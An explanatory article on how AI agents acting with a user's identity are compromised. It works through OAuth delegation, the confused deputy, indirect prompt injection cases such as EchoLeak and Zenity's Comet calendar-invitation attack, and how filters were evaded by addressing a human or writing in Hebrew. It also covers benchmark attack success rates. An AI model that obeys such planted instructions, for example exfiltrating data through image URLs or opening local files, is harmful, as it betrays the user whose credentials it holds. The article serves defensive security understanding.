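# How AI agents that act with a user's identity get compromised: prompt injection, malicious workflows and runaway loops

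## What it means for an agent to act as its user

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next action and ordinary software carries it out. Many agents now work inside a person's own accounts. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, can draft and send email, create documents and update calendar entries. Microsoft's series on securing AI applications (2026) contrasts this with earlier tools that only read content and produced text. A user-identity agent acts with a person's own credentials or delegated permission instead of an account of its own. If it is misdirected, it can do whatever the person can do, within any limits set beforehand. Instructions hidden in something the agent reads can misdirect it, as can a stored workflow that an attacker has tampered with or can trigger, or a loop in which the agent keeps invoking itself.

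Dana, a hypothetical software developer, has an AI assistant that can read and send her mail, edit her calendar, open and share her files, change the code in her team's repository and manage servers in a cloud account that her employer pays for. Every morning at seven, while Dana is asleep, it sorts the overnight mail and drafts replies. People with no access to her accounts can still put text in front of the assistant. Anyone can email her or send her a calendar invitation, and customers can file problem reports on the repository. Microsoft (2026) describes nearly the same combination of access in its guidance on agent permissions. Each connection, whether to mail, documents, support tickets or source code, can seem harmless when reviewed alone, but together they let the agent take actions that nobody approved as a whole.

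### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the central cycle of every such agent, using OpenAI's coding agent Codex as the example. Suppose Dana asks her assistant to arrange a call with a supplier. The software around the model first combines standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and Dana's request into a prompt. This prompt is the model's context, which is everything the model can take into account when it produces its next output. The model then returns either a final message for Dana or a request for a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and the values to run it with. For example, it might request a mail search for the supplier's name.

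The model cannot search anything itself, so the software runs the search, appends the result to the context and queries the model again. With the supplier's email in its context, the model may propose a calendar entry, which the software creates. The loop repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call, which ends the turn and hands control back to Dana.

Dana's request and the supplier's email therefore end up in one sequence of text. Codex gives each item in its opening prompt a role that indicates how much weight it should carry, but the role doesn't prevent the model from following instructions in a low-weight item. Codex also sends the accumulated history with every new query, so a sentence the agent read in its second step is still in the prompt at its fortieth, unless a summary has replaced it.

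Only the software that executes an agent's calls can enforce a firm limit, and that software often comes from several makers. Codex runs its own shell tool, which executes typed commands on the computer, inside a sandbox that restricts file and network access. Bolin points out that the sandbox does not cover tools from MCP servers, programs that offer tools to an agent through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. Those tools have to enforce their own guardrails.

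### Credentials, tokens and scopes

When the software searches Dana's mail, it must give the mail service a credential, which is anything that proves a right of access. A credential can be a password, an API key, an access token, or a session cookie, which is the string a website stores in a browser after the user logs in.

The crudest way to give a program access to an account is to share the password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists several problems with this. The program has to store the password, it gets far more access than it needs, and the owner can shut it out only by changing the password, which shuts out every other program too. The OAuth standard instead gives the program an access token, a string that stands for a specific scope and lifetime. The scope is the list of actions and data that the token permits. In Hardt's example, a customer wants a printing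 service to print photos that she keeps on another site. She logs in to a server that the photo site trusts, and that server issues the printing service a token for the photos without revealing her password.

Access tokens are usually short-lived. A sample token in Microsoft's documentation lasts 3,269 seconds, or about 54 minutes. A program that needs access for longer can hold a refresh token, a separate credential that it uses to get new access tokens without asking the user again. On its consent page, Microsoft describes this permission as "Maintain access to data you have given it access to".

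This is a large improvement on passwords, but it leaves two gaps that matter for agents. The first is theft. Microsoft's identity platform issues only bearer tokens, and as Jones, Nadalin and colleagues explain in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, the holder of a bearer token can use it without further proof of eligibility. A thief can therefore use a stolen token until it expires. The second gap exists even without theft, because a scope restricts the kind of action but not the reason for it. If Dana's token permits sending mail, it permits both replying to the supplier and forwarding a contract to a stranger.

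### Whose permissions apply

The most direct way for an agent to act as its user is to work inside a session the user has already opened. Claude in Chrome is a browser extension that reads pages, clicks links, types and fills out forms "using your existing logins", according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. The agent needs no token of its own, because the browser already holds Dana's cookies. On every site where she is logged in, the agent has her permissions, except for whatever the extension or her employer's administrator blocks. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* describes an option in which the password manager 1Password fills in the login, so the password never enters the model's context. Once the login succeeds, though, the agent is working in a signed-in session like any other. The same page says users remain responsible for everything the agent does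 in the browser, including purchases and published messages.

Similarly, a shell lets the agent use Dana's computer with Dana's permissions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a mode in which it asks before its file tools touch anything outside the folder where it started. Anthropic says this boundary is only a permission prompt, and a shell command the user approves "can still write anywhere your user account can". Agent runtimes that people install and run themselves, such as OpenClaw, raise the same issue. Microsoft writes that OpenClaw inherits the trust and the risk of the machine and of every identity it can use.

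On-behalf-of access is narrower. Here the agent exchanges a user's token for one that lets it act with that user's permissions. Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* gives the sequence for agents, which in Dana's case runs as follows:

1. Dana signs in to a chat application, which obtains a token that identifies her and names the agent's service as its intended recipient.
2. The chat application passes this token to the agent's blueprint, Microsoft's term for a template that holds the credentials for a family of agents.
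3. The blueprint presents its own credential to Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, and gets back a second token tied to the particular agent.
4. The agent sends both tokens to Entra ID and asks for a named resource and scope, such as reading Dana's mail.
5. Entra ID checks that Dana's token names this blueprint as recipient and that the second token belongs to this agent. If so, it issues a third token, which the agent presents to the mail service.

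Microsoft's *Agent 365 Identity* says the agent can then work "as if the user is performing" the actions. The agent can do only what the scopes list, and only as far as Dana could do it herself. Microsoft keeps roles attached to the user so that the exchange does not give access to resources the user should not have. An assistant with a scope for files can open Dana's files and the ones colleagues share with her, but not her manager's private folder.

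However, Dana may not have chosen the scopes. In Microsoft's scheme, an administrator approves permissions on the blueprint, and the agents made from it inherit them. An individual agent cannot show Dana a consent screen. With a refresh token, an agent can also keep working in the background after Dana has left, which would make a seven o'clock mail run possible.

Services differ in whether they can tell the agent from the user. Jones and colleagues distinguish impersonation, in which the agent is indistinguishable from the user within the rights granted, from delegation, in which the agent keeps its own identity and visibly represents the user. Microsoft's on-behalf-of exchange is a form of delegation because its tokens list the user as subject and the agent as actor. This record helps people reconstruct events afterwards, but it does not by itself reduce what the agent can do.

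In the remaining arrangement, the agent signs in with its own account and has only the rights assigned to that account. Microsoft recommends this for agents that run in the background without a human user, such as one that monitors network logs. The account can also have a mailbox and a place in the organizational chart. If an attacker misdirects such an agent, the agent can't reach Dana's mail unless someone has granted it access.

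An agent with a separate account can still have a lot of power, so the account's safety depends on which permissions people grant it. Compass Security tried to assign 1,041 permissions to agent identities in Microsoft's system. The system blocked 97 and allowed 944. Compass Security classes six of the allowed permissions as dangerous, including one that lets the agent assign administrative roles. The test measured what an administrator could grant, and real agents may hold far fewer permissions.

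Real deployments mix these arrangements, and Microsoft reports that teams consistently fail to say clearly which identity an agent is using. Dana's assistant, for example, uses on-behalf-of tokens to reach her mail, calendar and files, but it reaches the repository and the cloud account through a shell on her laptop, where she has already signed in to both. Her permissions apply in both cases, but only the tokens carry a list of scopes that someone approved for the agent.

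### The confused deputy

The underlying problem is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, at the computer time-sharing company Tymshare. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file in its own system directory, so the operators gave it permission to write files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one day a user named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system allowed the write, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

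Every component had done what its designers intended. The user was not allowed to touch the billing file, but the compiler was allowed to write in that directory. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler running "with authority stemming from two sources", its own license and the permissions of whoever invoked it. It had no way to specify which of the two it was using for a given write. Checking file names would not have helped much, because some users had legitimate reasons to send output to that directory. The term "confused deputy" now usually means a program that is tricked by a less privileged party into misusing its legitimate authority.

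Dana's assistant is also a confused deputy, though the roles differ from those in Hardy's case. Hardy's compiler had authority that the person who invoked it lacked. Dana both invokes the assistant and supplies its authority, and the less privileged party is someone else, such as the sender of an email. The on-behalf-of exchange doesn't detect this, because both tokens are genuine and Entra ID cannot determine whether the request to forward a contract began with Dana or with a sentence in her inbox. An agent with its own account is closer to Hardy's compiler, since a junior employee might get it to fetch something that the employee may not see. Separate accounts therefore change whose authority can be misused but don't prevent the misuse.

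The problem is worse for a language model than for the compiler, which could be confused only about a file name, because the model takes in its instructions and the material it reads as the same kind of text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy" and argues that engineers can repair a classical confused deputy but can only reduce the risk from a language model. On this view, an agent's designer should assume that, in the worst case, an attacker can use the agent's tools directly.

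### Three routes to compromise

Indirect prompt injection exploits this confusion most directly. An attacker plants instructions in content that the agent will read, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. The attacker needs no password and no access to the agent. In Anthropic's example, a user asks for draft replies to some emails, one of which contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's other mail to the attacker. Dana's seven o'clock run would be a natural target, because it reads whatever arrived overnight and she is not watching.

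In the workflow route, an attacker reaches the agent through a workflow, which is a stored sequence of instructions, tools and triggers that the agent runs repeatedly. Dana's morning mail run is one. A workflow may load skills, which are packages of instructions, often with scripts, that equip an agent for a kind of task. A workflow is poisoned when an attacker has put harmful instructions or code in it or in a component it loads. Microsoft treats this separately from injection because the attacker supplies code as well as text, and says that installing a skill for OpenClaw "is basically installing privileged code". Even a workflow that isn't poisoned is open to outsiders if their actions can trigger it. If Dana configured her assistant to start work whenever a customer filed a problem report, any customer could start it and choose the first thing it read. The attack would then usually continue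 as an injection, so the two routes overlap in practice.

A runaway loop is a series of repeated model calls, tool calls or agent invocations that no effective limit stops. It can begin without any hostile text or code, because the cycle Bolin describes continues until the model's output no longer includes a tool request. Length alone doesn't indicate a problem, since a legitimate task might take hundreds of calls in one turn. The finite size of the context doesn't guarantee a halt either, because Codex automatically replaces a conversation that grows too long with a shorter version and carries on. The reliable way to stop a loop is a bound, which is a limit enforced outside the model, such as a maximum number of turns, a timeout or a spending cap. Without one, Dana's assistant could trade automatic replies with a supplier's automated assistant all night.

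Calling a runaway loop a compromise stretches the word, because security engineers usually mean that an adversary has gained access or control, and in an accidental loop nobody has. But the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts both attacks on agents and accidental harms to users under agent security, and Microsoft traces agents' mistakes both to malicious input and to "task drift" during long-running work. In an injection, a poisoned workflow or a runaway loop, the agent keeps acting under Dana's authority after it has stopped doing what she wants. Messages go out in her name and her employer is charged for the cloud usage, whether or not anyone intended it. In that sense her authority is compromised even when her credentials are still secret. The damage can differ a good deal, though, because an attacker can pick the most valuable target within the agent's permissions, while an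 accidental loop mostly repeats or extends the work the agent was already doing.

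## How injected instructions take over an agent

Developers train language models to follow written instructions, and most of an agent's usefulness comes from this ability. Dana can describe a job in one sentence and leave the steps to her assistant. Indirect prompt injection exploits the same ability.

### One stream of text

An operating system records who gave a command separately from the command itself. When a program tries to delete a file, the system checks which user started the program, and the program can't change that record by wording its request differently. A prompt has no such record. Role labels like the ones in Codex are themselves text, which the model processes together with everything else. Training makes the model more likely to favor passages with certain labels, but this is only a tendency, and an attacker can work against it, for instance by imitating the labels.

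The software developer Simon Willison coined the name "prompt injection" in September 2022. He explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that he took it from SQL injection, an older attack on databases. In an SQL injection, a website pastes a visitor's input into a database command, and the visitor types something that the database runs as part of the command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the input separately, so that the database never runs the input. A language model has no separate channel for data, so programmers can't use the same fix.

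Willison also complains that people confuse injection with jailbreaking, in which the user is the attacker and tries to talk a model out of its safety rules. In an indirect injection, the user is the victim. *Not what you've signed up for*, a 2023 paper by Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, introduced this form and showed that text in retrieved documents and web pages could change a model's behavior without the user intending it.

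### The stages of one attack

Suppose an attacker wants the contract that Dana is negotiating with her supplier. He first has to plant instructions somewhere her AI assistant will later read them. Email makes this easy, as long as the message gets past the spam filter. He sends Dana an ordinary question about a conference and adds, further down, what looks like a note on how to handle replies. If the assistant read only a folder that Dana's team can edit, he would have to compromise a colleague first.

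At seven o'clock the assistant retrieves the new mail, and the software copies each message into the model's context. The planted instructions reach the model only if they are in the text that the software copies. If the mail tool returned only senders and subject lines, the attacker would have to fit the instructions into a subject line. If the assistant fetches only messages relevant to a question, the attacker's message also has to match the question. But the software may copy text that Dana would not see if she opened the message, such as white letters on a white background.

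For the attack to work, the model must then act on the note rather than ignore it or report it to Dana as suspicious. The outcome depends on the note's wording and the model's training, and it can vary between identical runs because model output is partly random. Here the attacker needs the next output to be a search of Dana's files for the supplier's name, which looks like normal work.

The software can still block that search if it has no search tool, if the token's scope doesn't cover the action, or if Dana has to approve it first. Her assistant has the tools and the permissions, and she is asleep. The loop has to run at least once more before the agent can send the contract, so the model must keep following the attacker's plan after the search results come back, when the injected note is still in its context.

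Finally, the action has to take effect. Even at this stage, a mail service that delivered only to known addresses would stop the contract. Once the message is delivered, Dana can't get it back. If the attacker had wanted files deleted instead, the damage would have been inside her account, and she might have been able to restore them from a backup.

All of these conditions must hold, so a defender needs to break only one. Some are easier to break reliably than others. The model follows the note only with some probability, whereas ordinary software enforces the token's permissions and the list of allowed recipients as fixed rules.

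### When an instruction counts as an injection

Much of what an agent reads contains legitimate instructions. A supplier might ask Dana to include three possible dates in her reply, and a good assistant would do so. It would therefore be wrong to define injection as any case in which an agent follows an instruction that it found in an email. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, propose a definition that depends on where the instruction came from and on whether the resulting action serves the user's task. They use these symbols:

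- a is the agent's action, and Tr is the record of its earlier actions and observations.
- o is the objective in the user's request.
- x is an input that functioned as an instruction for the action, and L(x) is the set of sources it came from.
- S_auth is the set of sources that the system has authenticated, such as the logged-in user.
- H_a(a, Tr, o) equals 1 if the action serves the objective and 0 if it does not.

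Without its time subscripts, the condition for an indirect prompt injection is:

∃ s ∈ L(x) : s ∉ S_auth, and H_a(a, Tr, o) = 0

An attack has occurred when at least one source of the instruction is unauthenticated and the action does not serve what the user asked for. Sending Dana's contract to a stranger meets both conditions. Including the three dates meets only the first, because the supplier is an outsider but the dates help with the reply. Siu and colleagues make the same point with a recipe from a website. An agent that obeys "bake at 350°F" has followed an outsider's instruction but has not been attacked.

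The definition specifies what a defense would need to know, but no one can compute all of it. It relies on L, H_a and the function that identifies x, which it treats as "oracles", ideal components that real systems can only approximate. One approximation is to have a second language model judge whether an action fits the task. If that model reads the same hostile text, an attacker can try to mislead it too.

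The framework's full security condition also conflicts with one of its examples. In the example, a user asks an agent to order ingredients, and the recipe page contains an instruction to use a particular payment card. Siu and colleagues call this a security violation because only the user should choose the card, even though paying serves the task. But their condition accepts an unauthenticated source whenever H_a equals 1, and it separately requires H_a to equal 1 for every action, so any action that meets the second requirement also passes the source test. The payment is therefore secure under the formula, and it isn't an injection under the definition above either.

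An attacker can profit without making the agent leave its task. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a seller who can write only the text attached to its own product. The text contains generic directions to promote the product, connect it to whatever the agent knows about the user, and offer help with adopting it. The seller never sees the user's private information and doesn't change any facts about the product. The researchers used GPT-5 as the assistant in three test environments, with 144 combinations of task, user profile and difficulty per condition. Compared with neutral text, the seller's text increased the share of cases in which the user chose its product by an average of 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points in the three environments.

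The users in that experiment were language models, so the figures may not apply to people. The attack still shows how much depends on H_a. An agent that recommends a product meeting the user's main requirements is arguably doing what the user asked, even though a seller chose the product.

### What the attacker needs

Willison gives a simpler test: an attacker can steal data through an agent that reads private information, takes in untrusted content from outsiders, and can send something out. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Without private data there is nothing worth stealing, without untrusted content the attacker can't reach the model, and without an external channel the data can't leave.

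Dana's mail connection provides all three, because her inbox holds private messages and messages from strangers, and the assistant can send replies. The external channel is the easiest to overlook. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request, load an image or show the user a link as an external channel, because an attacker can get the model to put stolen data in the URL.

The trifecta is a good test for data theft but not for other kinds of harm. To delete the code in Dana's repository, an attacker needs untrusted content and a tool that can delete. Only the untrusted content is among Willison's three ingredients, since the agent doesn't have to read anything private or send anything out. A payment needs untrusted content and a tool that pays, which makes two of the three if the payment counts as external communication. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*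 (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler has already found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into cryptocurrency payments. The steered recommendations in Wang and colleagues' experiment combine untrusted content with private data, and they need no external channel because the harm comes through the user's own decision.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the list to cover these cases. Under the rule, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of three properties in a session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to "change state or communicate externally". In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed the change and agreed that the trifecta covers only data theft. But he objected that Meta's diagram marked as "safe" the combination of untrusted input and the ability to change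 things, which can do harm even without private data.

Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property includes every sensitive system, so an agent without it can change only things that don't matter to the user's security. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk". The reply makes the rule consistent, but the difficulty is now deciding what counts as sensitive. Dana's repository does, because losing it would hurt her, whether or not the code is secret. Someone applying the rule would have to make the same judgment about everything the assistant can alter.

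### Leaks that the user does not see

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) is a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let an attacker steal data. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes how the research group Aim Labs built the attack. Before Copilot answers an employee's question, it looks up related material in her mail, files and chats and adds it to the model's context, so the attacker only had to send her an email. Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, classify the theft as remote and unauthenticated, meaning the attacker needed no account in the victim's organization.

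The attack worked only if Copilot retrieved the email, so the researchers wrote a long message with many sections, each on a different office topic, such as onboarding or leave of absence. This made it more likely that some section would match whatever the employee asked about. Microsoft had placed a classifier in front of the model to catch injections. The researchers got past it by addressing the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning AI or Copilot. The instructions were to take the most sensitive information in Copilot's context and build a web address from it.

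In the last stage, Copilot's reply contained an image whose address included the stolen data, and the employee's browser requested the image automatically, so no tool call was needed. Two safeguards should have prevented this. Copilot removed external links and images from its replies, but it missed a less common way of writing them. The browser could load images only from approved sites, but these included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request. The email also contained an instruction never to refer to it, so that Copilot would not list it as a source.

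Aim Labs calls EchoLeak a zero-click attack, which is accurate in that the employee didn't have to open the email or do anything unusual, though she still had to ask Copilot something. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finished the patch that May. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives its severity score as 9.3, which is critical, and cites Microsoft's statement that no one had exploited it in the wild. EchoLeak is therefore evidence that such an attack was possible in a widely used product, but it isn't known to have led to any theft.

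In a laboratory experiment, *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this kind of leak stays invisible. The researchers built an agent around qwen2.5:7b, a small open-weight model, and always gave it the same request, to summarize a web page. The agent's software automatically fetched a preview of the page, including parts a reader never sees. The researchers call this implicit injection, because the user hasn't asked for the hidden text and doesn't know the agent has read it.

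The researchers put the malicious instructions in the page's title, description field, body or link text. The agent reached the page either directly or through redirects, and the instructions were to send the secret either in one request or in four fragments. The researchers ran each of the 16 resulting configurations 30 times. The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs (88%). In 95% of those successful attacks, the user received a summary that looked harmless. The agent never contacted the server in 120 control runs with benign pages.

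When the injected instructions called for sending the secret in a single request, 238 of 240 runs reached the server, compared with 185 of 240 when they called for sending it in fragments. Splitting a secret makes each request look less suspicious, but it limited the attack by giving the model a longer procedure to get right.

Lan and colleagues then tested defenses against the simplest version of the attack, which had succeeded in all 30 runs. Telling the model never to follow instructions from web content reduced this to 20 of 30. Wrapping the page in tags and telling the model that their contents were untrusted made no difference. With both measures, 17 of 30 attacks still worked. Restricting the agent to a list of permitted web domains stopped every attack at the last stage, blocking the connection when the agent still tried to contact the attacker in all 30 runs.

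The setup favored the attacker. The secret was already in the context, the standing instructions were minimal, and the model was small and much weaker than those people use now. The researchers argue that more capable models might be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better, but they didn't test any. We therefore can't infer much about Dana's assistant from the 88%. The finding about harmless-looking summaries is more general, since any agent can make a web request without mentioning it in its answer, and checking only the answer would miss such a leak.

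### Changing the situation instead of giving orders

An agent has to act on facts it finds while working toward a goal. If a page says that a form has moved, the agent should go to the new address. An attacker can therefore leave the user's goal alone and supply false facts that make a harmful step look necessary, as fraudsters do with people. Suppose Dana asks her assistant to return a signed contract, and it finds an email saying that her supplier now receives signed contracts through a new portal. The email contains no text addressed to an AI and no command to ignore previous instructions, but the assistant may upload the contract to the attacker's site while trying to do what Dana wanted.

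Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* documents an attack on Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, that relied heavily on false information. Zenity (2026) made the attack public on March 3. The researchers sent a calendar invitation to a test account, and the victim asked Comet to accept the meeting. The top of the invitation looked normal, but below many blank lines the researchers had written that the usual accept button didn't work, that accepting involved opening links and files, and that the agent should continue on a certain website. They formatted some of this text like Comet's internal reminders and added a fake button that Comet treated as real.

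The website had a button labeled "Accept the meeting", which led to the files on the user's computer. The instructions, in Hebrew, presented the next steps as a treasure hunt and avoided words like "password". Comet searched the folders, opened a file of dummy credentials, and turned its contents into a "code". It then visited a web address that included the code, which delivered the contents to the researchers. In one version of the attack Comet displayed a warning after the data had left, and in another it displayed none.

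Zenity Labs calls the technique "intent collision", because the agent merges the user's request and the attacker's instructions into one plan. The commands in the invitation, such as the one to follow the website's instructions, worked because of the story around them. A direct order to read the user's files would have had nothing to do with accepting a meeting, and the researchers expected it to be easy to detect. Once the context included the claim that accepting a meeting involved opening files, opening them looked like part of the task.

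The researchers ran this demonstration on accounts they controlled and refined the text until it worked reliably. Other tests suggest that Comet isn't the only vulnerable browser. Horne (2026), in *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach*, reports that the security firm LayerX got all six AI browser tools it tested to leak data by presenting the request as a game with its own rules. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) describes a University of Washington study of seven browsers with built-in agents. Browsers normally stop one website from reading another's data, but in four of the seven, an injection on one page could get around that rule by having the agent read the other site.

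### What a filter for commands can catch

Many products scan incoming text for instructions aimed at an AI. These scans can stop crude attacks and are worth keeping. But the EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's classifier because the email's instructions were addressed to a person, and Zenity Labs found that switching to Hebrew made Comet's guardrails easier to evade. Ravia says such classifiers are hard to train because good collections of real attacks are scarce. He considers emails like EchoLeak's very difficult, but not impossible, to detect.

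A stricter filter would not solve the problem, because the same words can be harmless or harmful. Siu and colleagues give the example of an instruction to delete a certain file, which is a normal request when the user wants a cleanup and an attack when it comes from a stranger during some other task. A filter that checks only the text must block both or allow both. False facts are even harder to filter. To stop the email about the supplier's new portal, a filter would need information about whether the supplier really has one.

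Attackers can also try more than once. Willison notes that vendors often advertise filters that catch 95% of attacks, which he calls "very much a failing grade". If an attacker sends Dana 20 differently worded emails, and the filter has an independent 95% chance of catching each one, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Real attempts aren't independent, but a careful attacker may do better than 64% by testing the wording in advance. The Zenity Labs researchers tested theirs on their own copy of Comet, and write that an attacker could then succeed against the real target with a single invitation.

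An attacker can also misuse a person's access without prompt injection, by triggering tasks built into the agent. The attacker writes no instructions for the model, so there is no text to scan. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Manifold Security found a way for any other browser extension to trigger built-in tasks in Anthropic's Chrome extension. Anthropic's extension started these tasks when the user clicked, but it didn't check that the click was real. A forged click could make Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar.

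Perplexity's main fix for the Comet attack changed the browser's code so that the agent could no longer open addresses on the user's computer, whatever its context contained. The fix therefore didn't depend on recognizing hostile text. Four days after Perplexity issued the first version, Zenity Labs confirmed that it blocked the original attack but found that a different prefix on the address got around it. Perplexity issued a second patch, and Zenity Labs confirmed on February 13, 2026, that it worked. Zenity Labs also showed that a manipulated invitation could let an attacker take over a user's account with the password manager 1Password. The Decoder reported that Perplexity and 1Password had both shipped fixes but that users had to turn some of them on, which left the default configuration exposed.

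## How often injections succeed against current models

Developers measure an agent's resistance to injection by its attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of attacked scenarios, in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. A model's rate can vary widely between settings. VentureBeat reported that all 200 injection attempts against Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model instead operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

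### What the rate depends on

Part of that spread comes from the setting. A coding agent reads files and program output, a browser agent reads web pages, and an agent that operates a whole computer reads whatever is on the screen. Dana's assistant also uses connectors, which link a model to services such as mail and file storage. A good result in one setting is weak evidence about the others.

OpenAI has retired its connector test because recent models pass nearly all of it, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model. Such a test can no longer show whether a model resists injection in general or has only learned to handle familiar attacks.

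The number of attempts matters because developers use the same term for both the share of single attempts that succeed and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. The second figure can rise but not fall as the attacker keeps trying. It matters more to someone choosing an agent for sensitive mail, because one successful theft is enough to cause harm.

The remaining differences come from the attacks and the defenses. An attacker who revises the text after seeing the model's response usually succeeds more often than one who sends a fixed message. Safeguards such as a scanner for incoming text lower the success rate, so a figure for the model alone can overstate the risk in a finished product. Testers also prefer attacks that have worked before, which makes their collections much more dangerous than a random sample of hostile email.

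### Why 200 attempts did not reach 100%

If each attempt against Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the chance that 200 attempts would all fail would be (1 − 0.178)^200, or about 10^−17. The success rate after 200 attempts would be practically 100%, but the measured rate was 78.6%.

The likely explanation is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Anthropic's computer-use test for a later model, Opus 5, has 14 scenarios, and 78.6% and 57.1% match 11/14 and 8/14. If the test for Opus 4.6 also had 14 scenarios, the attacker succeeded in 11 of them without safeguards and never in the other three. If each attempt in those 11 scenarios had a 22.7% chance of success, the average for a single attempt across all 14 would be the measured 17.8%. After 200 attempts, the attacker would almost certainly have succeeded at least once in each of the 11, which gives the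 measured 78.6%. Other combinations of success rates would also fit.

In general, if an attempt succeeds with probability p_i in scenario i, and there are N scenarios, the expected share broken after k attempts is:

(1/N) × Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^k]

This is never higher than 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the average of the p_i. With more than one attempt, the two are equal only if every scenario is equally vulnerable. A calculation from the average therefore overstates how many scenarios a persistent attacker will break. It also understates the risk in the more vulnerable scenarios, where an attacker who finds one can succeed far more often than the average suggests.

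### Attackers who adapt

Until recently, many developers tested defenses against fixed collections of known attacks, which can overstate how well the defenses work. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and injections. Attacks on most of these had success rates near zero in the developers' own tests. The new tests adapted the attacks to each defense: a program or a person proposed an attack, observed the result, kept whatever came closest to working and tried again. After enough rounds, attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defenses.

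Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 cites this work and warns that static tests can give "a false sense of security". For coding and computer use, Anthropic tests with Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. Shade uses search, reinforcement learning and human insight to improve its attacks over time.

The coding test is only partly adaptive. Gray Swan's attacker refines its attacks against earlier models, and Anthropic then applies them to the new one. The resulting success rate may therefore be lower than an attacker could reach by working on the new model directly. In the computer-use test, the attacker optimizes directly against the test cases.

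Anthropic argues that its tests also favor the attacker, who can practice on the exact scenarios and try each one many times, whereas real attackers usually don't know how the target has set up its agent and are more likely to be detected if they try repeatedly. This argument is fair for a private system that one company built for itself, but weaker for a product that anyone can install, because an attacker can practice on a copy, as Zenity Labs did with Comet.

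OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a test in which an automated attacker, also called GPT-Red, targeted an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. GPT-Red refined its attacks on a simulated agent that closely resembled the real one, then used them on the real one. The attacks got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order.

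### From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5

Anthropic released Opus 5 in July 2026 as the successor to Opus 4.8. The table gives results for both models with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before acting. Each percentage is the share of attempts that succeeded, and the brackets show in how many scenarios at least one attempt succeeded.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 without safeguards | Opus 5 without safeguards | Opus 5 with safeguards |
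|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) |
| Computer use | 200 | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) |
| Browser | 10 | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |

The attack success rate per attempt fell by a factor of roughly 8 to 13 in one release, but the number of broken coding scenarios fell by less than half. An attack that very rarely succeeds can still break a scenario when it is tried 200 times.

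The successful attacks were also concentrated in a few scenarios. In computer use, all of the successful attacks against Opus 5 without safeguards came from a single scenario, where the success rate was about 7.6%, or 14 times the average. In the browser test, attacks worked about 43% of the time in the 11 scenarios where at least one succeeded. If Dana's assistant resembled one of those 11, her risk would be much higher than the 3.70% average.

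Extended thinking doesn't reliably make models more resistant. It lowered the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser. More capable models don't always resist better either. In Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded against Mythos 5 29.7% of the time with thinking on, compared with 0.93% for Sonnet 5, a less capable model. In computer use, Mythos 5 did better, at 0.82% compared with 2.25% for Sonnet 5. Lan and colleagues had suggested that better instruction-following might make capable models easier to attack, but these results don't show a consistent relationship between capability and resistance.

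The safeguards in the table are mostly other AI components. In coding and computer use, Anthropic added probes, which inspect the results of tool calls and flag apparent injections before the model acts on them. In the browser, it tested auto mode, which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past both. For Opus 4.8 with thinking on, auto mode reduced the browser rate from 31.5% to 0.08%, a single success.

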